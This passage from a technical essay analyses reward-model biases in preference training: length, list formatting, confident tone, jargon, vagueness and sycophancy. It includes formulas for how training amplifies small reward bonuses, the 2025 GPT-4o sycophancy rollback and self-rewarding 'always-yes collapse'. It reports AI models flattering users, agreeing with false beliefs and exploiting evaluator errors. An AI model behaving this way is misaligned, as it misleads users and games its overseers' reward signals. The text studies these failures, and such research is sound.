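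People may also be unaware of what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI responses. After controlling for the prompt, the model and the order of presentation, length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, but the survey of priorities didn't cover it. This doesn't prove people like length for its own sake, since longer answers often contain more information.

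A reward model can learn to favour length even if no annotator cares about it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that this usually happens because annotators follow instructions to choose the more informative response. That response usually has more words, so the reward model learns to give longer responses higher scores.

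Comparison data can leave it unclear whether evaluators prefer information or length. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, $w_1 \times \text{information} + w_2 \times \text{length}$. As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting such a model to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If, in suitable units, the difference in length equals the difference in information in every pair, the predicted choices depend only on $w_1 + w_2$. A model that scores only information then fits the data as well as one that scores only length, though the two disagree completely about a padded answer with no information. More pairs of this kind don't help separate the weights, but pairs in which the shorter answer is more informative do. Real datasets contain some of these, so separating the weights is usually difficult but not impossible.

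**Similar extrapolation.** When the comparisons don't determine a score, it depends on the model the reward model started from and how it was trained. Christian and colleagues tested this by training reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the two models' preferences for achievement and relationship words differed most at the start. The difference narrowed for the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. In their experiments, mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Reward models built from the same pretrained model can therefore extrapolate alike without anyone intending it.

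Judges from different model families also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different judge models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in training seed. The paper finds that model family, prompt style and seed do not by themselves explain the shared errors. Sometimes the policy and the judge make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves, which inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models.

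### How training amplifies a small bonus

Even a slight bias in the score can have a large effect on the policy. To find the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. This gives

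$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \text{constant},$$

which is the earlier exponential formula in logarithmic form, with $\pi_0$ again the starting policy.

Now take a feature that a share $p$ of the starting policy's responses have, and suppose that having it adds a bonus $b$ to the score. If the scores are otherwise distributed identically with and without the feature, every response that has it gains an extra factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. Adding up the probabilities on each side gives

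$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{b/\beta}.$$

Suppose the feature appears in 10 per cent of responses, so its odds are 1 to 9. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.25 multiplies the odds by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, which raises the feature's frequency to about 58 per cent. A bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises it to about 94 per cent. Only the ratio of the bonus to $\beta$ matters, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the bonus.

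Bonuses of this size correspond to mild preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose a response with the feature over an otherwise equal one 56 per cent of the time if its lead is 0.25, and 62 per cent of the time if its lead is 0.5. The policy can therefore produce the feature far more consistently than the annotators preferred it.

The bonus is the sum of the feature's effects on all three parts of the score, and training does not distinguish between these effects. In the opening example, the three reward models scored the padded answer higher by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If each model gave every padded answer the same bonus, policies that began by padding 10 per cent of the time would end at about 69, 45 and 86 per cent. An error-free evaluator would score padded answers 0.2 lower, and training against it would reduce padding to 1.5 per cent. The shared error makes all three policies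 pad more, while the specific errors change how much each one pads.

How often a trained policy uses "Certainly" would depend on the reward model. If the policy starts out using the word in 10 per cent of its responses, a reward model that gives it a bonus of 0.25 would raise that to 58 per cent, and one that gives it a penalty of 0.25 would lower it to below 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real algorithms only approximate. It also assumes that the bonus is independent of everything else that affects the score and that it is constant, although a real reward model may reward length on some prompts and not on others. Finally, it assumes that $\beta$ stays fixed, whereas *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust it during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

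A KL target would limit the shift, but perhaps not by much, because amplifying a common feature takes little KL divergence. Making a feature that appears in a tenth of responses appear in all of them requires at least $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats, which is less than the 3.6 nats of best-of-100 selection. A feature that the starting policy never produces has odds of zero, and in this formula no bonus can change that.

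### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues work out this mechanism for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user states or implies. Their definition leaves out errors that the model would make without any such cue. They drop the assumption of a constant bonus. Let $p$ be the starting policy's probability of agreeing with the user, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting responses. The change in the probability of agreeing is then

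$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy on that prompt therefore increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. With a constant bonus, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{b/\beta}$ and the formula reduces to the one above. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting policy almost always corrects the user, so training changes such a policy little unless the reward gap is very large.

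When $\beta$ is large and the policy moves only slightly, the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores. If agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones, sycophancy increases. When $\beta$ is smaller, optimization is stronger and rare high scores matter more, which can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 3 one time in ten. Agreement has the higher average, and training at $\beta = 2$ makes it more common. At $\beta = 1$, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh this advantage, and agreement becomes less common. Conversely, a few flattering responses with very high scores could make agreement more common.

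Best-of-n selection works similarly. It multiplies a response's probability by $nU^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher. With $n = 10$, a response at the 90th percentile becomes almost four times as likely, and a median response becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. Selection therefore increases sycophancy when responses that agree with the user are overrepresented near the top of the ranking.

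Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the annotators' preferences. For each pair of an agreeing response and a correcting one, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly and data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

Annotators can choose agreement in most comparisons even when agreeing responses have a lower average score than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons, but under the Bradley-Terry model its average score is about 0.09 lower. When the annotators' choices don't fit that model, the fitted reward can favour correction even though the average log-odds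 favour agreement, unless the log-odds margin is large enough relative to the fitting error.

This bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it can favour opposite claims when different users ask about the same topic. Balancing a dataset between two sides of a debate would not remove it. Annotators might reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions make reward models more sycophantic when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, but they don't test this.

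Their experiments used factual questions to which they added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the correcting responses did on the rest. The split was similar for three reward models with different architectures and between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

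The team next split the prompts by the direction of the measured gap and applied best-of-n selection to a different policy. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the amplification step, since the responses used to measure the gap came from other models. The second policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it, but this compares only one pair of models, and other aspects of the training could have contributed.

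It is less clear that agreement itself caused the reward gaps. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses and did not control for length or emotional tone, so the reward models may partly have been rewarding an encouraging style. The similar shares across the three reward models are also weaker evidence of a shared error than they seem, because each model could favour agreement on a different third of the prompts.

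The theory also suggests correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of each agreeing response whenever $m_1 > m_0$ on a prompt with a false belief. With a constant bonus, this penalty equals the bonus. Shapira and colleagues prove that the correction returns agreement to its starting rate while changing the trained policy as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence, but they did not test it in training. The correction requires a detector that recognizes agreement even when it is only implied, and a policy trained against the detector could learn to exploit its errors.

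## Length, formatting, confidence and flattery: what has been measured

Shapira and colleagues did not separate agreement from length and tone. Doing so requires pairs of responses that differ in agreement and as little else as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features and compared evaluators' choices with people's. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on questions with known answers.

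### Changing one feature at a time

To study length, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen an ordinary answer to a question while changing nothing else, then shorten the result. They gave evaluators the two rewrites to compare. They left out the original answer because any rewriting can alter the wording in ways unrelated to length, and this way both versions had been rewritten. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each.

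Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For question $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the evaluator favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. The ideal skew is the rate at which people choose the feature, which need not be 50 per cent. The team tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, trained on the same set of comparisons, and three general-purpose language models as judges. The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4 per cent of pairs, averaged over the five features.

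Skew measures how often a feature raises the score, not by how much, so a high skew doesn't show that training will amplify the feature much. For example, a reward model that gave every list a bonus of 0.01 would have a skew of 100 per cent on otherwise equal pairs, but with $\beta = 0.1$ training would multiply the odds of a list by only about 1.1.

Miscalibration depends heavily on how lopsided the choices are. If an evaluator picks the feature with probability $s$ and people independently pick it with probability $h$, they disagree at a rate of $s(1-h) + h(1-s)$. That is 18 per cent if both rates are 90 per cent, and 50 per cent whenever people are evenly divided. Miscalibration can therefore be low just because the evaluator and people lean strongly the same way, even if their choices on particular answers are unrelated.

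Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three came from the developer Skywork, which trained them in the same way on different language models (Llama with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), was also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The fifth dated from 2023 and was built on a smaller network called DeBERTa. The four newer models were at or near the top of a standard ranking of reward models.

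### Length

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that length correlates with people's choices in preference datasets, but the correlation alone can't show whether length itself or the information in longer responses influenced those choices.

In the rewriting experiment, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, and people chose it 33.7 per cent. People therefore do not share this bias, at least when the extra words add little. The judge models' choices also differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

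The three people often disagreed about which version was better, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by scoring a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The length pairs averaged 0.72, slightly below the 0.75 expected from three people tossing coins. The majority's verdict on any single pair is therefore weak evidence of which version is better. The overall rate of 33.7 per cent is more trustworthy, since it is clearly below half even with only about 90 usable pairs.

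Fein and colleagues used grade-school maths problems to avoid relying on human judgement. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (both averaged under 200 words), and a wordier version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words. They then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by guessing.

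| Reward model | Correct solution at ordinary length (%) | Same solution made wordier (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |

The older model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones until the correct ones were longer. All four newer models often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Some of the drop in score may be deserved, though, because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the longer versions may have introduced mistakes or muddled explanations.

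The newer models don't penalize length in general. Across the varied prompts of the benchmark RewardBench 2, their scores correlated with length at between 0.27 and 0.47, against 0.61 for the older model. Those figures pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlations shrank. For the newer models, they ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 on open-ended instructions and from −0.02 to 0.03 on maths problems, against 0.17 and 0.30 for the older model. So the newer models give lower scores to solutions that someone has deliberately padded, but their scores barely vary with the ordinary differences in length among a policy's own maths solutions.

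### Formatting

Reward models chose the version formatted as a list 89.5 per cent of the time, the largest skew in the experiment. People chose it about as often. Miscalibration was about 15 per cent, the lowest of the five features, compared with over 50 per cent for both vagueness and jargon.

This is good evidence that people share the taste for structure. It is weaker evidence that reward models know when structure helps, because two unrelated evaluators that each chose the list 89.5 per cent of the time would disagree on only 19 per cent of pairs. (The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. That is probably a copying slip, since otherwise many of the plainer versions would have kept their lists, and the result would be hard to explain.)

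The preference also appears in the data that trained these reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. The rate for structure is lower than in the rewriting experiment, plausibly because responses in ordinary data differ in many other ways, some of which matter more than layout.

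### Whether rewarding length or structure is an error

An evaluator is biased toward a feature only if it rewards the feature more than the feature is worth. If readers like lists and find them easier to use, an evaluator is right to score lists higher. The same could be true of length, since a longer answer may explain more. Higher scores for lists or longer answers are therefore not enough to show bias.

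Holding correctness fixed avoids the problem in some cases. Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to be sensitive to length, provided that wordiness alone does not make it prefer an incorrect answer. Readers may differ on how much explanation a maths solution needs, but hardly anyone would rather have a short wrong solution than a long correct one. The fall in AllenAI's model from 81.2 to 56.2 per cent therefore reflects mistakes by nearly any standard.

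The test works because correctness matters more than style, so it detects a bias only when the bias outweighs the difference in score between a correct and an incorrect answer. If a reward model always prefers the longer of two correct solutions, the answer key can't show whether that is an error, because two solutions with the same final number can differ in how much they help a student.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the trade-off between length and quality is harder to measure, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. Human choices can replace the key, as they do in the rewriting experiment, but people may share the evaluator's bias. Rewriting can also add substance by accident. In one of the paper's examples, the short answer is that exercise improves cardiovascular health and reduces stress, and the long version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least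 30 minutes a day. A reader could reasonably want that detail, so an evaluator that prefers the long version isn't necessarily rewarding padding.

Neither study establishes much of an error in how reward models score formatting. The evidence is much stronger for length, because the maths test and the human comparison both showed an error, although in opposite directions for the newer reward models. The differences in questions, rewrites and models could all have contributed to that reversal.

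### Confident tone, jargon and vagueness

To isolate the effect of confidence, Fein and colleagues wrote each answer in two forms, one that states it directly and one that begins by saying the speaker isn't entirely sure. They did this with correct and incorrect answers to questions from four collections covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

They argue that a reward model capable of judging the answers should rank them in this order:

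$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect}).$$

A hedge should slightly lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one, since a reader is less likely to rely on a wrong answer that comes with a warning.

All five models broke this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the older model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On roughly a fifth of the questions, a few words of doubt lowered the correct answer's score by more than its correctness had raised it. When both versions were wrong, the models usually preferred the direct one. The hedged wrong answer won more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations of model and collection. Skywork's Llama-based model preferred the hedged wrong answer on 0.7 per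 cent of the maths questions.

The preference for directness could do harm, because it mostly didn't depend on whether the answer was right. Skywork's Llama-based model preferred the direct version of the correct answer 93 to 100 per cent of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and 87 to 100 per cent of the time on questions where it didn't. Fein and colleagues also appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. The correlation between that choice and whether the model had picked the right answer was at most 0.35, and was about zero for the older model.

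Of the four features, confidence shifts evaluators' preferences in the most consistent direction. It is less clear whether people share this preference, because neither study asked people to compare hedged and direct versions of the same answer.

Jargon and vagueness can both make an answer seem more expert or more complete than it is. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, while people chose it 20.9 per cent of the time. The reward models' rate looks neutral on its own, and their bias is apparent only when compared with people's choices. The two disagreed on over 50 per cent of pairs. Unrelated choices at those rates would disagree on 49 per cent, so the reward models' choices carried essentially no information about which technical answers people would accept.

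Reward models scored vague answers, which mention many topics without saying much about any of them, higher about 61 per cent of the time. The human judgements used for comparison came from only three people, all authors of the paper, because the questions were about research on language processing and required specialist knowledge. They knew what the experiment was about, which could have influenced their choices, although they agreed with one another more than the recruited judges did on any other feature. In the paper's main example, the vague answer is also divided into a series of labelled points, so some of the preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

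### Flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied whether human annotators favour flattery. They took comparisons used to train an early Anthropic assistant, described each pair of responses by 23 interpretable features, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which response the annotator had chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that predicted a response would be chosen. As with length, a regression on existing responses can't fully separate the effect of agreement from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it.

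More recent evidence suggests that the human preference for flattery is weaker and more dependent on context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The margin was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. Annotators who reward agreement with a true claim are rewarding accuracy, so an average over all claims overstates how much they reward flattery.

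The rewriting experiment used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o made one version of each answer more agreeable and removed the agreeable language from the other. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. The judge models chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. By this measure, the judges have a flattery bias that people don't, and the reward models have none on average.

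Despite that average, the reward models and the human majority differed on 40.6 per cent of pairs. But people also disagreed with one another about as much as if they had chosen at random, so no evaluator could have matched the majority closely. The questions also had no correct answers, so a warm response to someone's opinion about art isn't sycophancy as Shapira and colleagues define it, because they use the word only for agreement with a false belief.

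The test by Fein and colleagues is closer to that definition. They selected the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and scored the options again. An evaluator unaffected by the suggestion would never have switched to a wrong answer, but the five models agreed with the user's wrong suggestion on about 24 to 63 per cent of questions.

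| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a correct suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

The table includes only questions that the model had already answered correctly. Yet when the user suggested that same correct answer, the older model abandoned it 40 per cent of the time (right-hand column). Its 63 per cent in the left-hand column therefore probably reflects instability as much as deference, and almost any change to the prompt might have changed its ranking. AllenAI's model did not have this problem with correct suggestions, so its 58 per cent is much better evidence of deference to the user.

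Sycophancy also varied by subject. Skywork's Llama-based model favoured 51 per cent of wrong suggestions on maths questions but only 12 per cent on a collection of factual questions. A single sycophancy percentage for a reward model would therefore depend as much on the mix of questions as on the model.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

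OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the update as a whole weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

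Before launch, automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

A trial with users was poorly suited to catching this error. The people pressing the feedback buttons and the people in the trial were all ChatGPT users reacting to responses as they received them, so a liking for agreeable answers would have raised the score in both training and the trial. The expert testers applied a different standard, which included OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave.

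The cause is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and lists other changes in the same update, including fresher data and the use of memory from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery that signal caused.

### The writing styles of particular models

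Length, lists, hedges and flattery are all easy to see. Fein and colleagues also looked for a preference that a reader would struggle to notice, namely for text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, they compared how probable the text is under model $k$ with how probable it is under nine other models:

$$\Delta s_k(x,y) = \frac{\log P_k(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq k}\frac{\log P_p(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

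A high value means that the text is more typical of model $k$ than of the others. Dividing by the number of bytes makes responses of different lengths comparable, and subtracting the median corrects for text that is probable under every model. They computed the value for 4,800 responses by 24 language models and correlated the values with each reward model's scores.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variation in how the reward models ranked responses, but a few were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For text typical of the older model Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.16 with the DeBERTa reward model, about zero with AllenAI's, and between −0.12 and −0.21 with the three from Skywork.

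A reward model doesn't necessarily favour the style of the language model it was built from. Skywork's Qwen-based reward models both gave a larger advantage to the style of Llama-3.1-8B than to that of their own base models, and the smaller one had a slightly negative correlation with its own base model's style.

Whether these are errors is also uncertain. Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as contamination of the reward by style. But they didn't hold quality fixed here, although they did for length and hedging, and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better than text typical of an older model. A difference in quality would explain why all five reward models agree about Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It wouldn't so easily explain why they disagree about Llama-2-7B, since the same responses can't be both better and worse than average.

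### Same feature, opposite signs

Two evaluators can have consistent but opposite biases. In the maths test, each of the five reward models had a clear tendency regarding wordiness, with changes in accuracy ranging from +34 to −25 points. The average change was about −5 points across all five models and about −15 across the four newer ones. The five therefore share only a slight bias against wordy solutions, and most of each model's bias is specific to that model. The shared bias is much larger among the four newer models.

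Language models can also differ in whether they reward or penalize flattery. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had three models rank responses under the same written principles, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. Each model also graded the responses on 89 criteria, and the researchers estimated how much weight each criterion carried in the rankings. The sycophancy grade depended on whether the substance of the answer changed when the user's opinion was removed from the prompt. The estimated weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma 3, close to zero for Alibaba's Qwen3 and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. These signs are less certain than those from a direct comparison of matched pairs, because each weight was estimated after accounting for the other 88 criteria, some of which may overlap with sycophancy, and because each model both graded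 and ranked the responses.

A difference in sign doesn't by itself make a bias arbitrary. To be a private convention, a bias would have to vary in direction between runs of the same training procedure, as the choice among nine identical levers does. Fein and colleagues tested only one finished model for each combination of training procedure and base model, so their results can't show how much repeated runs would differ. The results do look more orderly than chance, since the three Skywork reward models share a training procedure but not a base model, and all three penalize wordy solutions. Someone who knew that their developers had tried to remove a preference for length, and that such corrections tend to overshoot, might have predicted the direction.

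A policy that learned to pad correct maths solutions would score higher with the 2023 reward model but lower with the other four, whereas one that learned never to admit uncertainty would score higher with all five.

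## Whether a fixed reward model is a partner at all

A padding habit that pays with one reward model and costs points with four others resembles a Hanabi convention that fails with strangers. Spelled out as an argument, the comparison has four steps:

1. The policy and the evaluator are two parties to a game.
2. Training adapts the policy to this evaluator in particular.
3. The policy ends up with one of several options that would have served equally well.
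4. The policy therefore does badly with other evaluators.

Nobody seems to have made this whole argument in print, and it is reconstructed here from research on coordination and on reward hacking. Muglich and colleagues, for example, trace coordination failures with new partners to arbitrary conventions. The closest wording in the reward hacking literature comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), who describe in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* models that "overfit to the reward function" and exploit its "idiosyncrasies and peculiarities". They don't describe the reward model as a partner, or training as a game.

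Two other works are each related to part of the argument. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) treats a model that generates answers and a model that verifies them as players in a signalling game, but it uses the game to improve the answers of trained models, not to explain what training does. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that leading language-model agents fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even in very simple settings, but those partners are other agents, not reward models.

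### A partner that cannot respond

Developers usually freeze the reward model before they train the policy against it, so the policy makes a one-sided best response to a fixed rule. A frozen reward model has no options to choose between, no expectations about the policy, and nothing to gain from a high score. Lewis's definition requires everyone who follows a convention to have choices, expectations and preferences, so by his standard the policy and the reward model can't share a convention.

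*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that maximizing a learned verifier's score becomes an adversarial attack on the verifier, and that a sufficiently capable policy will eventually break any fixed verifier. The survey contrasts this with standard overfitting. "Attack" describes this one-sided relationship better than "convention" does, but "eventually" is too strong for a policy that a penalty keeps close to its starting point.

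A good reply for the convention reading is that partners in cooperative games can be frozen too. Suppose a partner always pulls lever 3. An agent that trains with this partner learns to pull lever 3, and then earns nothing with someone who pulls lever 7, even though the first partner never adapted. Researchers deliberately train agents with fixed partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, which *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes, one agent learns a best response to a population of self-play agents taken from different points in their training. Partners are also fixed at test time in zero-shot coordination, which, according to *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), doesn't allow agents to change their policies when they meet unseen partners.

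As far as the mathematics of training goes, the reply succeeds. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and its partner plays $b$. If the partner always plays $b$, the agent faces the reward function

$$R(a) = u(a,b),$$

and a learning algorithm works in the same way whether a partner or a reward model lies behind $R$. So a policy can overfit to one evaluator without that evaluator learning anything, and it can fail with other evaluators even if "partner" is the wrong word for any of them.

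The two cases differ in where the payoff comes from. In the lever game, the rules award the point, and the partner's choice only determines which lever earns it. A point from lever 3 is worth as much as a point from lever 7. But a reward model's score only approximates the true reward.

### Equally good for whom?

In this example, two agents need a shared code for their hints, and two codes are available. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

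| | Receiver reads code A | Receiver reads code B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses code A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sender uses code B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The pair can succeed in two ways, which are equally good for both agents. A second example is a policy that answers maths questions for an evaluator that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

| Policy's response | Evaluator's score | Value to the user |
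|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer that looks right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer that looks wrong | 0 | 0 |

This table needs a column for the user. It has none for the evaluator's choices because a frozen evaluator makes none. The evaluator scores a correct answer and a plausible wrong one equally, but the wrong one is worse for the user, who had no part in the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses an evaluator of this kind and shows that the training objective depends only on the probability of acceptance, so it does not distinguish correct responses from accepted errors.

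A tie in the score doesn't by itself make the answers worse. Suppose the policy starts out giving correct answers 20 per cent of the time, wrong answers that the reward model accepts 50 per cent, and answers it rejects 30 per cent. Under the exponential formula for a KL penalty, training multiplies the probability of both accepted kinds by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 5. With strong optimization, the three shares approach 29, 71 and 0 per cent. The average score rises from 0.7 to nearly 1, while accuracy rises only from 20 to about 29 per cent.

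One might object that many conventions harm outsiders. Two shops can use a private signal to keep their prices high, so that their customers pay more. The choice of signal is conventional because any signal would do. Perhaps the policy and the evaluator collude against the user in the same way. *Truth or Deceit?* defines collusion between its two players as an equilibrium in which the signals are unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

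But both shops profit from their signal, whereas a high score does not benefit a reward model. The score is only a proxy for the user's benefit, so that benefit should determine whether two options are equally good. By that standard, a correct answer and a convincing error are not equally good, and neither are a correction and a flattering reply.

### One model as writer and judge

An evaluator that changes during training is a better candidate for a partner. In self-rewarding training, the same language model writes the answers and judges them, so learning from the judgements changes the weights used for both. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Soft-SVeRL* that a policy trained against a separate, fixed verifier can raise its reward only by producing more of what the verifier already scores highly, but when the two share weights, the reward can also rise because the verifier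 has become more lenient.

Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. The model judged its own responses by answering yes or no to each item on a list of requirements, while a separate program measured whether the responses complied. Over 400 training steps, the measured reward rose but true performance fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent. They call this failure "always-yes collapse", because the model ends up approving nearly every item for nearly every response. When a frozen copy of the initial model did the judging instead, performance was 73.8 per cent after 200 steps, almost the same as at the start.

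The policy and verifier probably could not have settled on a different convention. A verifier that rejected every response would give the policy no reward, so the policy gains only from drift toward approval. Once the verifier approves everything, every response succeeds and the two have nothing left to coordinate.

The collapse is also avoidable. Dash and colleagues trained the verifier on examples with known labels and on recent outputs that it had judged confidently, and penalized "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0 per cent after 100 steps, a modest gain compared with the 84 to 85 per cent the same model reached in longer runs with larger, separate verifiers.

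Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much of the damage comes from changes in the judge. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judge its own answers on a safety task, with GPT-5's verdicts as the standard of quality. To make the judge worse by a controlled amount, they flipped some of the verdicts on which it had agreed with GPT-5. They compared runs that shared the same first update, after which the judge either stayed frozen or changed along with the policy.

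| Initial agreement with GPT-5 (%) | Further loss of quality, frozen judge (points) | Further loss of quality, changing judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1 | 0.1 | 12.8 |
| 17.0 | 6.0 | 48.8 |

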